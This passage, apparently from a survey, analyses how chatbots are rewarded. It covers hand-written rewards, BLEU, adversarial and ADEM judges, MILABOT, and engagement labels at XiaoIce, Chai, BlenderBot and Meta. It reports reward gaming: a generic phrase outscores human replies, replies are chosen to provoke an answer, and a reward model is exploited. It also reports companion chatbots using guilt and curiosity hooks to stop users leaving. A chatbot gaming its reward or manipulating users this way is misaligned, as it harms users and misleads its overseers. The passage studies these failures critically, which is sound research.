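VHRL beat the starting model by 0.22 on the total of four rating categories. In the study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, which had 36 to 56 ratings per chatbot, the 90% margin of error on a single category was usually between 0.3 and 0.5. With 100 ratings, it would be roughly 0.2 to 0.35, so a gain of 0.22 in the total could easily be due to chance.

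The result does support the smaller claim that VHRL could train a chatbot on these rewards without an obvious loss in ratings. That has some value because the offline method came last in the same test. But the result doesn't show that the combined reward improved conversations. It also doesn't show that five rewards work better than one, because this test included no single-reward chatbot and its totals can't be compared with those from the other test.

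The REINFORCE model scored 0.43 lower overall than the starting model. It scored 0.76 lower on diversity but 0.33 higher on contingency. People found the chatbot less varied even though half of the reward's weight was on avoiding repetition.

Later research has found several problems with combining rewards. One is that the reward that varies most can dominate if the designer doesn't standardise them. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to translate English into accurate, easy-to-read Japanese. One model learned to write simple English instead, which scored 0.99 on a readability formula designed for Japanese. A language-model judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers standardised each reward separately, the figure rose to 68.8%. Saleh and colleagues had already standardised their rewards, so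 they chose to let repetition dominate.

Adding rewards together also obscures which words earned which reward. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that if every word receives credit for the whole sum, most of that credit comes from rewards unrelated to the word, and the unrelated share grows with the number of rewards. Assigning each reward to the relevant words improved average results on three tasks, including writing database queries, but none of the tasks was open-domain dialogue.

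Even well-balanced terms can go too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained a small language model on everyday dialogue with two rewards, one for sharing words with a human reply and one for matching its intent. Raising either reward improved the replies at first and then made them worse. The best combination of the two was also different from the best level of each alone. (They judged quality by other automatic measures, not by human ratings.)

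Their solution was to give each reward a target $\theta_i$ instead of a fixed weight:

$$\max_\pi \min_{w \geq 0}\; v_0(\pi) + \sum_i w_i\,(v_i(\pi) - \theta_i)$$

In one version, $v_0$ measures closeness to the starting model, and $v_i$ is the expected total of reward $i$. The weight $w_i$ grows while that total is below its target and shrinks once it is above, so training does little to push the model past the target. This resembles the target rate for questions, except that training finds the weights. Somebody still has to measure quality to find the targets. Han and colleagues suggested a similar constraint for their chatbot that said "bye" too often. Training would optimize for heart emojis only while a separate helpfulness score stayed high.

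*Sotopia-RL* reports some more encouraging results, although its tasks are negotiation and cooperation, not small talk. Giving every utterance the score of the whole conversation led to a goal score of 5.61 out of 10, while scoring each utterance by its contribution led to 7.21. Adding rewards for maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge raised this to 7.81. But those scores came from GPT-4o, which had also supplied the training scores. Human raters gave 5.80 without the extra rewards and 5.89 with them.

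### Toxicity as a narrower target

The toxicity reward reduced swearing, as intended. Saleh and colleagues gave the chatbots 10,000 messages and counted the replies that contained swear words. The starting model swore in 1.5% of its replies, and training on this reward cut that rate by more than two thirds.

Toxicity is easier to specify than relevance or interest. The classifier learned from about 160,000 online comments that people had labelled for insults, threats, obscenity and similar faults, and it could usually recognise these from the words alone. As with repetition, the desired amount is close to zero, so a rule can always reward less of it.

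Counting swear words is a narrow test, though, since a reply can be cruel without them. A polite reply can also be useless. For example, when a user called the toxicity-trained chatbot an idiot, it answered that it was in its sunroom a lot.

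## Replacing written rules with automatic judges

For all the rewards described so far, a designer decided what makes a reply good and wrote a formula for it. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups instead tried to score replies using data, by comparing them with recorded human replies or by training a program to judge them as people would.

### Words in common with a human reply

The simplest automatic judge compares a reply with what a person actually said at that point. Chatbot researchers had borrowed one such comparison, BLEU, from machine translation:

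$$\text{BLEU-}N = b\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_n\Big)$$

$P_n$ is the share of the reply's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the human reply, and $b$ lowers the score of replies that are too short. If any $P_n$ is zero, the score is zero, though researchers often add a tiny constant to avoid this.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. In the recorded reply, the other person declines and asks to do something more active, while a chatbot accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the chatbot's reply scores 0.

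Liu and colleagues then checked how closely such scores follow human ratings. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each came with five replies: one by a person, three from different chatbots and one picked at random. Twenty-five volunteers from their computer science department rated how reasonable each reply was on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two who hardly agreed with the rest. The table gives rank correlations with the average rating, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

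| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (sequences of up to two words) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 (up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE (longest shared series of words) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Cosine of averaged word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic measures correlated significantly with human ratings on the Ubuntu chats. Measures based on word vectors can match different words with related meanings, but they can also score bad replies highly. In a conversation with someone who had never felt sadder, they gave a high score to a reply that ended "i'm just so happy for you". Liu and colleagues suspected that "happy" had a similar vector to "welcome", a word in the recorded reply.

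Even the 0.36 correlation was inflated. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) noticed that each message in the Twitter data began with a marker for who was speaking, and BLEU had been counting these markers as shared words. Without them, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell to 0.07, and none of the word-overlap measures correlated significantly with the ratings.

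Liu and colleagues suggested two kinds of automatic judge trained on data. One would distinguish human replies from a chatbot's, and the other would predict human ratings. They also warned that learning to judge conversation might be no easier than learning to converse.

### Fooling a classifier

The group that wrote the three reward terms of 2016 built a judge of the first kind. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, trained a classifier to estimate the probability $Q_+(x,y)$ that a person wrote reply $y$ in conversation $x$. This probability was the chatbot's reward, so training maximized

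$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y|x)}\,[\,Q_+(x,y)\,]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the chatbot's distribution over replies. The classifier kept learning too, with five updates for each update of the chatbot. Its examples were real replies from film subtitles and the chatbot's latest attempts.

This gives the reward a useful property that a fixed rule lacks. If the classifier is perfect and sees equal numbers of human and chatbot replies, its output is

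$$Q_+(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y|x)}{p_{\text{human}}(y|x) + p_\theta(y|x)}$$

If people answer a certain message with "I don't know" 1% of the time and the chatbot does so 19% of the time, the reply gets a reward of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.19), or 0.05. Once the chatbot's rate falls to 1%, the reward rises to 0.5. The reward for a phrase therefore falls as the chatbot overuses it, whereas Saleh and colleagues' question rule gave the hundredth identical question the same reward as the first.

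The classifier was far from perfect and the training was fragile. If the chatbot had a few bad updates, the classifier could recognise all the chatbot's replies. Every reply then got a low reward, so the chatbot could not learn what a good one would look like. Li and colleagues therefore alternated the adversarial updates with ordinary imitation of human replies.

"Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation" also describes a way to reward each word separately. If the chatbot answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", the word "I" shouldn't be penalized, because a good answer like "I am John" starts the same way. To score an unfinished reply, the researchers had the chatbot complete it five times and averaged the classifier's scores for the completed replies.

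For each of 200 items, three judges compared the new chatbot with a mutual-information model. They preferred the new chatbot's single replies by 62% to 18%, and its three-turn conversations with itself by 72% to 10%. The chatbot with the hand-written reward had also done well on whole conversations, but on single replies it had won by only 40% to 36%. Li and colleagues concluded that the adversarial reward was more general and effective. That may be right, but the two chatbots were never compared directly, and the tests used conversations of different lengths.

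Li and colleagues also kept some hand-written rules. They removed replies of fewer than five words from the training data, gave less weight to replies made up of common words, and penalized words the chatbot had already used.

A further test shows how unreliable the classifier's judgments could be. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier and measured how often it classified each chatbot's replies as human, a rate that would be 50% for a perfect imitation of people. The rate was 9.8% for the adversarial chatbot and at most 9.0% for the mutual-information model. It was by far the highest, at 37.2%, for a plain imitation model that drew each word at random according to its probability, even though one of that model's replies was "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects".

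Li and colleagues recognised the problem and, as a check, trained a classifier to tell each chatbot's replies from human replies taken at random from other conversations. The classifier was right 95% of the time for the adversarial chatbot but only 68% for the one that drew words at random. This suggests that the second chatbot's replies were hard to tell from real ones partly because they were so varied and irrelevant.

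Even a perfect classifier would have limits as a reward. People say "I don't know", lose interest and change the subject, and under the formula above the chatbot earns the most reward when it does these things exactly as often as they do. People also don't always want a chatbot to behave like a human. The raters in See and colleagues' experiment liked a chatbot that asked questions far more often than people did, and a human-likeness reward would have lowered that rate.

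Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a simpler human-likeness reward in *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*. A real reply from a recorded conversation earned +1, and a randomly chosen substitute earned −1. Because the substitutes are fluent too, this reward is closer to a test of relevance than the adversarial one. But random replies are usually far off topic, so a chatbot can learn to avoid remarks about football in a conversation about Lisbon without learning which of two remarks about Lisbon is better. Someone also has to decide what counts as a bad reply, and this reward treats all substitutes as equally bad.

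### A program that predicts ratings

The second kind of judge learns from people's opinions. Lowe and colleagues collected 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, some by people and some from chatbots, and had crowdworkers rate them from 1 to 5. They then trained a program called ADEM to predict the ratings. A recurrent network turns the conversation, a recorded human reply and the reply under test into vectors $c$, $r$ and $\hat r$, and the score is

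$$\text{score} = \frac{c^\top M \hat r + r^\top N \hat r - \alpha}{\beta}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $M$ and $N$, while α and β are constants that put the score on roughly the right scale. The score is high when the matrices map the tested reply's vector close to the vectors of the conversation and the human reply.

ADEM's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.44 on new conversations, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2. ADEM also ranked four sources of replies in almost the same order as people did, although four is a very small sample.

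The crowdworkers rated overall quality because they agreed less about other qualities. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.63 for overall quality and 0.57 for whether a reply was on topic. They reached only 0.31 for how informative it was, and 0.12 when an earlier wording of that question asked how specific it was. So these ratings can teach a program something about relevance but much less about how informative a reply is, which is part of what makes it interesting. Lowe and colleagues also pointed out that people often rate generic replies highly because they fit the conversation, and that a program trained on such ratings will do the same.

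Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) found ADEM easy to fool in *Re-evaluating ADEM*. They used Twitter conversations whose real replies people had rated 4 or higher on average.

| Reply given to ADEM | Mean score | How often it beat the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| The real reply | 2.75 | |
| The real reply with its words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| The real reply without punctuation | 2.85 | 64% |
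| The conversation so far, repeated back | 3.03 | |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

A chatbot trained on these scores could answer everything with "fantastic! how are you?" and score higher than a person. ADEM compares each response with a recorded human reply, so it could serve as a reward on recorded conversations but not on new ones generated in self-play.

The formula helps to explain why one phrase works everywhere. For a given conversation and human reply, the score is

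$$a^\top \hat r - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}, \qquad a = \frac{M^\top c + N^\top r}{\beta}$$

The score is linear in $\hat r$, so moving the reply's vector in the direction of $a$ always raises it. If $a$ points in a similar direction for most conversations, a phrase whose vector lies far enough in that direction will score well in nearly all of them.

Sai and colleagues also searched 470,000 Twitter messages for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each conversation. These replies averaged 3.93, well above the real replies, but people rated a sample of 250 at 1.9. In one conversation, someone was getting over a cold. ADEM gave 2.9 to a wish that it would clear up soon, which people rated 5, and 3.9 to an offer of an autographed copy of something, which people rated 1. A decent correlation with human ratings on ordinary replies is therefore little evidence that a judge is accurate on the replies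 it scores highest. Reinforcement learning with a judge searches for high-scoring replies in much the same way.

In a retrospective for the website ML Retrospectives, Ryan Lowe accepted most of this criticism. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had used ADEM to evaluate a chatbot. A student had found that it gave short replies an average score of 3.5 whether or not they were relevant. Lowe attributed this to the small dataset and to crowdworkers writing the shortest acceptable replies, which he found understandable because his team had paid them badly and offered no bonus for longer ones. He also disclosed an early test, omitted from the paper, in which ADEM's scores had no correlation with the human ratings that Liu and colleagues had collected.

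### MILABOT and the Alexa Prize

Unlike ADEM, MILABOT was tested in live conversations. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), who describe it in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, entered it in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which people talked to university chatbots through Amazon's voice assistant and could rate each conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

MILABOT had 22 separate programs that proposed replies, including templates, a question-answering service, a generator of fun facts and neural networks trained on Reddit. A few replies, such as the answer to "What is your name?", always took priority. Otherwise, a trained policy picked one of the candidates. This limits reward hacking because the policy can't write a strange string of words that gets a high score from the judge, but it can still pick bland candidates too often.

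To train the policy, Serban and colleagues collected 199,678 ratings from crowdworkers, who saw a short stretch of conversation and four candidate replies. The instructions defined 5 as "highly appropriate and interesting" and 3 as acceptable but not interesting. The scale therefore combined relevance and interest into one number, and it gave no guidance on how to rate a fascinating reply that was slightly off topic.

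The crowdworkers often overrated generic replies. Such a reply is fine once but tedious when a conversation is full of them, and someone who rates one reply at a time doesn't see the repetition. Serban and colleagues corrected the ratings by hand. They lowered every 5 to a 4 for four of the programs, and took a point off any reply made up entirely of very common words. These corrections added a rule against dull replies to the data, much like the rules in the hand-written rewards.

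A neural network then learned to predict the ratings from 1,458 features of the conversation and the reply. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.38 with new ratings. When it chose the replies, about 8% were excellent and 46% were still poor or very poor.

Crowdworkers' ratings of single replies might not match what users thought of a whole conversation, so Serban and colleagues also trained a reward model on users' own scores. It was a linear regression on 23 features, among them the predicted crowd rating, the length of the reply, the user's sentiment, signs of confusion and the number of turns so far. Training minimized

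$$\sum_d \sum_t \big(g_\phi(h_t^d, a_t^d) - R^d\big)^2$$

where $g_\phi$ is the model's prediction, $h_t^d$ is conversation $d$ up to turn $t$, $a_t^d$ is the chatbot's reply, and $R^d$ is the score the user gave at the end. Every reply in a conversation has the same target, so a good reply in a conversation that later went wrong counts as a bad one.

Trained on 4,340 conversations, the model predicted users' scores with a mean squared error of 0.96, little better than the 0.99 from always predicting the average score. The rank correlation between its predictions and users' scores was 0.19. Serban and colleagues noted that one misunderstanding could ruin a score, and that speech recognition errors, the user's mood and expectations of games or quizzes also affected it. Most of these influences can't be detected from the 23 text features the model used.

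They then tested six ways of choosing replies, each with about 200 users. The margins of error on the scores are all about 0.2.

| How MILABOT chose its replies | User score | Messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: the question-answering service if it had a reply, otherwise templates | 2.86 | 31.8 |
| Highest predicted crowd rating | 2.80 | 34.9 |
| The same network, trained further on the reward model | 2.74 | 27.8 |
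| REINFORCE on users' scores | 2.86 | 37.5 |
| REINFORCE on the reward model | 2.84 | 34.6 |
| Q-learning on predicted crowd ratings, in simulated conversations | 3.15 | 30.3 |

Neither policy trained on the reward model beat the fixed rule. The winning policy used the crowd ratings instead, with rewards from −2 for a very poor reply to 2 for an excellent one. Its simulated conversations were quite crude. A model predicted the type of the user's next message, such as a question in a negative mood, and the simulator then picked a recorded conversation that ended with a message of that type.

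The winner's lead did not last when Serban and colleagues twice repeated the test with only the winner and the policy that had learned from users' scores. The winner scored 2.92 against 3.06 in the first repeat and 3.06 against 3.03 in the second, and neither difference was significant. They suggested the audience had changed, with fewer children as the summer holidays ended and more people who had already tried rival chatbots. That is possible, but chance could also explain much of the original lead, since 3.15 was the best of six noisy results.

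Conversation length was again a poor guide to quality. In the first test, the policy with the longest conversations only tied with the fixed rule on users' scores. Serban and colleagues called its conversations highly engaging but also suspected that some users were repeating themselves in the hope of a better answer.

Users' scores also depended on the subject. With the two best policies, conversations in which MILABOT asked an opening question about animals, films or food averaged 3.17, while those with a question about news or politics averaged 2.91. Serban and colleagues thought this was probably because many users were children. If so, a reward model trained on these scores would give higher rewards to topics children like, which might not suit adults who want to discuss politics.

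### Separate judges for relevance and interest

A single rating does not show whether a reply was off topic or just boring. In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (2019), Yi, Goel and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers four yes-or-no questions about each chatbot reply in more than 15,000 Alexa Prize conversations. They then trained a neural network to predict all four answers. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each prediction and a separate human rating of how coherent and engaging the reply was.

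| Question about the reply | Share of "yes" | Accuracy | Matthews correlation | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it comprehensible? | 80% | 84% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Is it on topic? | 45% | 64% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Is it interesting? | 16% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Do I want to continue? | 71% | 75% | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The program's accuracy on interest was 83%, slightly below the 84% it would get by always answering "no". The Matthews correlation corrects for this, since it is 0 for a program that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. For interest it was 0.12, and without the hand-designed features that Yi and colleagues added, such as the topic and the similarity between message and reply, it was 0.

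The crowdworkers also had a narrow definition of an interesting reply. The reply had to give new and relevant information, such as an extra fact about a baseball player the user had asked about, so a good joke might not have qualified.

Yi and colleagues used the judges to choose among 15 candidate replies from a chatbot. They also used them to train the chatbot, which learned to raise the sum of the judges' scores while it continued to imitate recorded replies. Four annotators rated the results from 1 to 5 on 250 exchanges.

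| Chatbot | Coherence | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| Trained on the judges' scores | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Choice among 15 candidates | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Both | 2.55 | 2.31 |

Choosing among candidates helped much more than training did, which fits the earlier results with *DialoGPT*. The gain was larger for engagement, though the replies were still not good. When asked about Fox News, the combined version generated "I heard about this news talked about this". The annotators' kappa for these final ratings was 0.42, which is moderate agreement. Yi and colleagues gave no kappa for the labels used to train the judges.

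It is also unclear how much the judges of relevance and interest contributed to the result. To turn four scores into one choice, Yi and colleagues trained another small network to pick the candidate with the higher BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference response. The reference was an Alexa Prize chatbot's response from a highly rated conversation, so the final choice still depended on overlap with another chatbot's words.

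### Language models as judges

Current language models can judge a reply without comparing it with a recorded one and without thousands of labelled examples. They would probably detect a backwards sentence. But their scores can still differ from people's in open-ended dialogue. In the *Sotopia-RL* experiments, for example, the extra rewards raised the scores given by GPT-4o much more than those given by human raters. Part of that gap may come from the trained model learning to produce what GPT-4o scores highly, since GPT-4o had also scored its training data.

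People's disagreement with each other limits how well any judge can do. In *AttuneBench* (2026), pairs of human raters agreed on 58% of choices between two options. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first option, two people picked at random agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.58 when $p$ is 0.7. A judge that always sided with the majority would then agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. If opinion is more divided on some choices than on others, but people agree with each other equally often on average, the judge would agree with a randomly chosen person less than 70% of the time. A language model could therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still disagree with any one of them on three choices in ten.

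## Rewarding engagement in deployed chatbots: Chai and BlenderBot

A company with millions of users can count what people do instead of asking for their opinions. Microsoft did this with XiaoIce, a companion chatbot it launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures the chatbot's success by conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns in one sitting, which reached 23. This number is also the reward in the paper's mathematical description of XiaoIce, although in practice the developers improved the chatbot by trial and error.

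Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could game the average number of turns per session. A reply like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a chat, but few people come back to a chatbot that keeps saying it. Booking someone a ticket ends the chat sooner and may bring them back. They therefore averaged turns per session over one to six months and also counted active users. The user count matters because an average over sessions leaves out everyone who has quit. If half the users left and the rest began to talk for twice as long, turns per session would double.

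*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to its users. The longest session it reports lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, an average of one every 15 seconds. A session that long could at least as easily be a sign that something was wrong.

In 2023, two studies turned such signs of engagement into training labels. The researchers wrote a simple rule by hand to mark each recorded reply as good or bad according to what the user did next. They then trained a reward model to predict these marks. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies and sent the one the model rated most likely to be good. Neither study used reinforcement learning to update the chatbot itself.

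### Chai's labels

Chai is an app on which people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. Most of the researchers worked for the company behind the app, which had a commercial interest in longer chats. The paper is unfinished, with the letter X in place of some figures, but the main results are complete.

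One rule labels a reply by whether the conversation continued. In a conversation of $N$ exchanges, $N - i$ further user messages follow reply number $i$, and its label is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \geq K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $K = 1$, only the last reply counts as bad. With $K = 2$, the last two do. (The formula printed in the paper labels one reply both ways, but the explanation in words gives this rule.)

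The other rule labels a reply 0 if the user pressed a button to get a different one, and 1 if not. With $K = 1$, the two rules would label an invented conversation with the traveller from Lisbon as follows.

| Chatbot's reply | What the traveller does | Continued | Not regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you play football?" | Asks for a different reply, then carries on | 1 | 0 |
| "Did you try the custard tarts?" | Answers | 1 | 1 |
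| "Sleep well!" | Goes to bed | 0 | 1 |

Irvine and colleagues trained small reward models, with 124 million parameters, to predict the labels. At every turn the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

$$r_i = \underset{r \in \{r_i^1, \dots, r_i^4\}}{\text{argmax}}\; R(r)$$

They then ran a thirty-day test on separate groups of new users, one for each reward model and a control group that used the chatbot without one. Each group in their retention tests had at least 10,000 users. The table gives the changes relative to the control group. Retention is the share of users who chatted on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

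| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the paper does not give the baseline retention. If 10 in 100 users had remained without a reward model, a gain of 30.3% would mean that about 13 remained with one. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the difference between 30.3% and 24.7% could be due to chance, but the difference between 24.7% and 12.1% is probably real.

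### Why longer chats did not bring people back

The model that lengthened conversations the most also had the smallest effect on retention. Irvine and colleagues explain the longer conversations by noting that a model trained to predict whether users will continue is naturally better at getting them to do so. They don't explain why the other label improved retention twice as much.

Users regenerated 7.9% fewer replies with the model that predicted regeneration and 8.7% fewer with the continuation model, so the two models removed about the same number of replies bad enough to replace.

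Another possibility, which nobody tested at Chai, is that the continuation model kept some people chatting after they wanted to stop. A cliffhanger or a provocative question can prompt one more message without making the user glad they stayed. XiaoIce's designers had the same worry about replies that prolong one chat but hurt the next one.

The continuation label is also a noisy measure of quality, since people stop chatting because dinner is ready. Irvine and colleagues found that an artificial delay of one second per reply shortened conversations by 3.0%, and a delay of two seconds by 6.1%, although the chatbot was the same. And the rule always counts a successful goodbye as a failure. "Sleep well!" is a good last reply, yet it gets a 0 because it is the last one. (Meta's reward for heart emojis had the opposite fault, since it taught the chatbot to say "bye".)

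In Saleh and colleagues' small test, the chatbot with the longest chats had the worst ratings. Chai's result is less extreme, because every reward model improved both chat length and retention, but it comes from thousands of people who used the app by choice.

Retention is the better proxy of the two because by the next day the pull of an unanswered question has mostly worn off, and the user has to decide to open the app again. But it measures only whether people came back, not why they did or whether the app did them any good. People return because the chats are fun, because they have nobody else to talk to, or out of habit. Someone who used the app to get through a bad month and then no longer needed it counts as a loss.

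Irvine and colleagues call retention "the overall metric that commercial entities will often aim to optimise". They assumed that people who find replies captivating will talk longer and return more often. That may be true, but people who do so aren't necessarily better off. The thirty-day results include no measure of how users felt, and the app's star ratings were of little help because 84% of rated replies had the maximum of four stars.

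### BlenderBot and the reply that gets a reply

Chai's results don't show what kind of reply the reward models preferred. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, gave from August 2022 to January 2023. They labelled each reply by signals such as whether the user answered, whether the answer had at least 20 words, and whether an emotion classifier classified the answer as joyful. They then trained a separate model to predict each label and used it to choose among 20 candidate replies.

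Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with an ordinary BlenderBot reply to the same conversation, and the majority decided the winner. The preference gain in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 checked 200 replies of each kind for the faults in the other columns. It agreed with the researchers on these simpler questions more than 90% of the time.

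| Replies chosen to draw | Preference gain | Controversial | Off-topic | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| An answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| A positive or neutral answer of 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
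| A positive answer of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| A joyful answer of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 12.0% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

The "any answer" label is Chai's continuation rule with $K = 1$. Using it on BlenderBot produced no preference gain and led to more replies that were controversial, unfriendly or off-topic. Pang and colleagues suspected that the chatbot was provoking people into sending one more message. This is plausible, since a traveller who has just praised Lisbon will probably respond to being told that Lisbon is overrated.

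The evidence for this harm is suggestive but not overwhelming. Out of 200 replies, the number of controversial ones rose from 34 to 49, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce, and the number of off-topic ones rose from 23 to 32, which chance could easily produce. The fall from 34 controversial replies to 17 with the joy label is less likely to be due to chance.

Joy probably worked better because a person who has been provoked will answer but will seldom sound joyful. The joy label depends on how the user reacted to the reply, like the sentiment reward in the 2019 experiments at MIT, while the "any answer" label counts delighted and irritated answers equally. The long-answer label doesn't distinguish them either. It had the largest preference gain but also more unfriendly replies, and Pang and colleagues noted that a long message may be a tirade.

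Two details of the test slightly favored the better labels. The crowdworkers' instructions described a good response as sensible, engaging and friendly, which gave an advantage to any label that made the chatbot friendlier. Pang and colleagues also began with 100 comparisons per label and collected another 100 only for the labels that were doing well. Any luck in the first 100 therefore still counted toward those labels' final scores, while the −1 for "any answer" is based on only the first 100.

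None of the labels made the chatbot clearly more relevant. The lowest off-topic rate was 11.0%, compared with 11.5% for ordinary BlenderBot. With the joy label, off-topic replies that sought information rose from 3% to 8% of all replies, though the total off-topic share barely changed. Pang and colleagues thought the chatbot might be asking slightly irrelevant questions to keep people engaged. The crowdworkers did not rate interest separately.

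Pang and colleagues also cautioned that a chatbot which avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as anger about an injustice or an unfortunate event in someone's day. They did not measure this, but the labels give a reason to expect it. If a user writes that their dog has died, a kind reply will probably draw a sad message, which the joy label counts as a failure, so a cheerful change of subject might score higher.

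### From choosing replies to training on them

Both studies are fairly reassuring about the size of the side effects, but that is partly because choosing among candidates limits them. If the chatbot writes $n$ replies independently, each with probability $p(y)$ of being reply $y$, then

$$P(y \text{ is sent}) \;\leq\; P(y \text{ is among the } n) \;=\; 1 - (1 - p(y))^n \;\leq\; n\,p(y)$$

So selection could make a reply at most 4 times as common on Chai and at most 20 times as common on BlenderBot. A nonsensical exploit that the chatbot would write once in ten billion replies would still almost never appear. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, as *DialoGPT*'s parroting showed.

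The tests therefore show that these labels help predict which ordinary replies keep people talking, bring them back, or please a judge. The tests also show which faults accompany those replies. They don't show how a chatbot trained on the labels would behave, and it could do more harm than the rise in controversial replies suggests. Irvine and colleagues called their work a first step towards reinforcement learning. Pang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to others and warned that it might need protection against reward gaming because their classifiers were imperfect. The classifier for "any answer" was right 68% of the time on balanced test data.

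Meta later trained a much larger system to be engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a language model for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained it with reinforcement learning, mainly using a reward model trained on annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. Seven-day live tests measured breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much the people who used them did so). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the one before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

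Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, but breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Its replies were also full of emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot into a region where the reward model was unreliable, and they kept that rate below 65% from then on.

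Nie and colleagues also built a model like Chai's, which predicted whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. In a small study, its scores mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model. But they judged it and their other models of user reactions unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. The models could score well by recognising the type of chat, such as romantic role-play or a request for a picture, or by detecting the user's mood from earlier turns, without assessing the latest reply. They used the continuation model only to help choose sampled replies as training examples.

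### What engagement does for users

Nie and colleagues judged success by engagement, so their gains don't show whether users benefited. Other recent studies have examined how companion chatbots hold people's attention and how their users fare.

A reward for continuing the conversation conflicts most clearly with the user's wishes when the user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with companion apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. On five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving through guilt, curiosity, pressure or similar tactics. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. A sixth app, designed for wellbeing, did this in none of its replies.

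The audit did not cover how the companies had trained their chatbots, so it can't show that a reward for engagement caused these replies. Chai, whose published labels count every goodbye as a failure, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five. The evidence that these replies keep people chatting is much stronger. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants sent an average of 3.60 more messages when the companion replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell.

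Curiosity accounted for part of the extra time, and with some of the more forceful messages, people stayed to object. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a repeat of the experiment, people expected about as much enjoyment from continuing whether or not the chatbot had used the hook, between 56 and 58 out of 100 in every group. Users restated their intention to leave in 75.4% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell. A label based on whether the conversation continued would count all 250 as successes.

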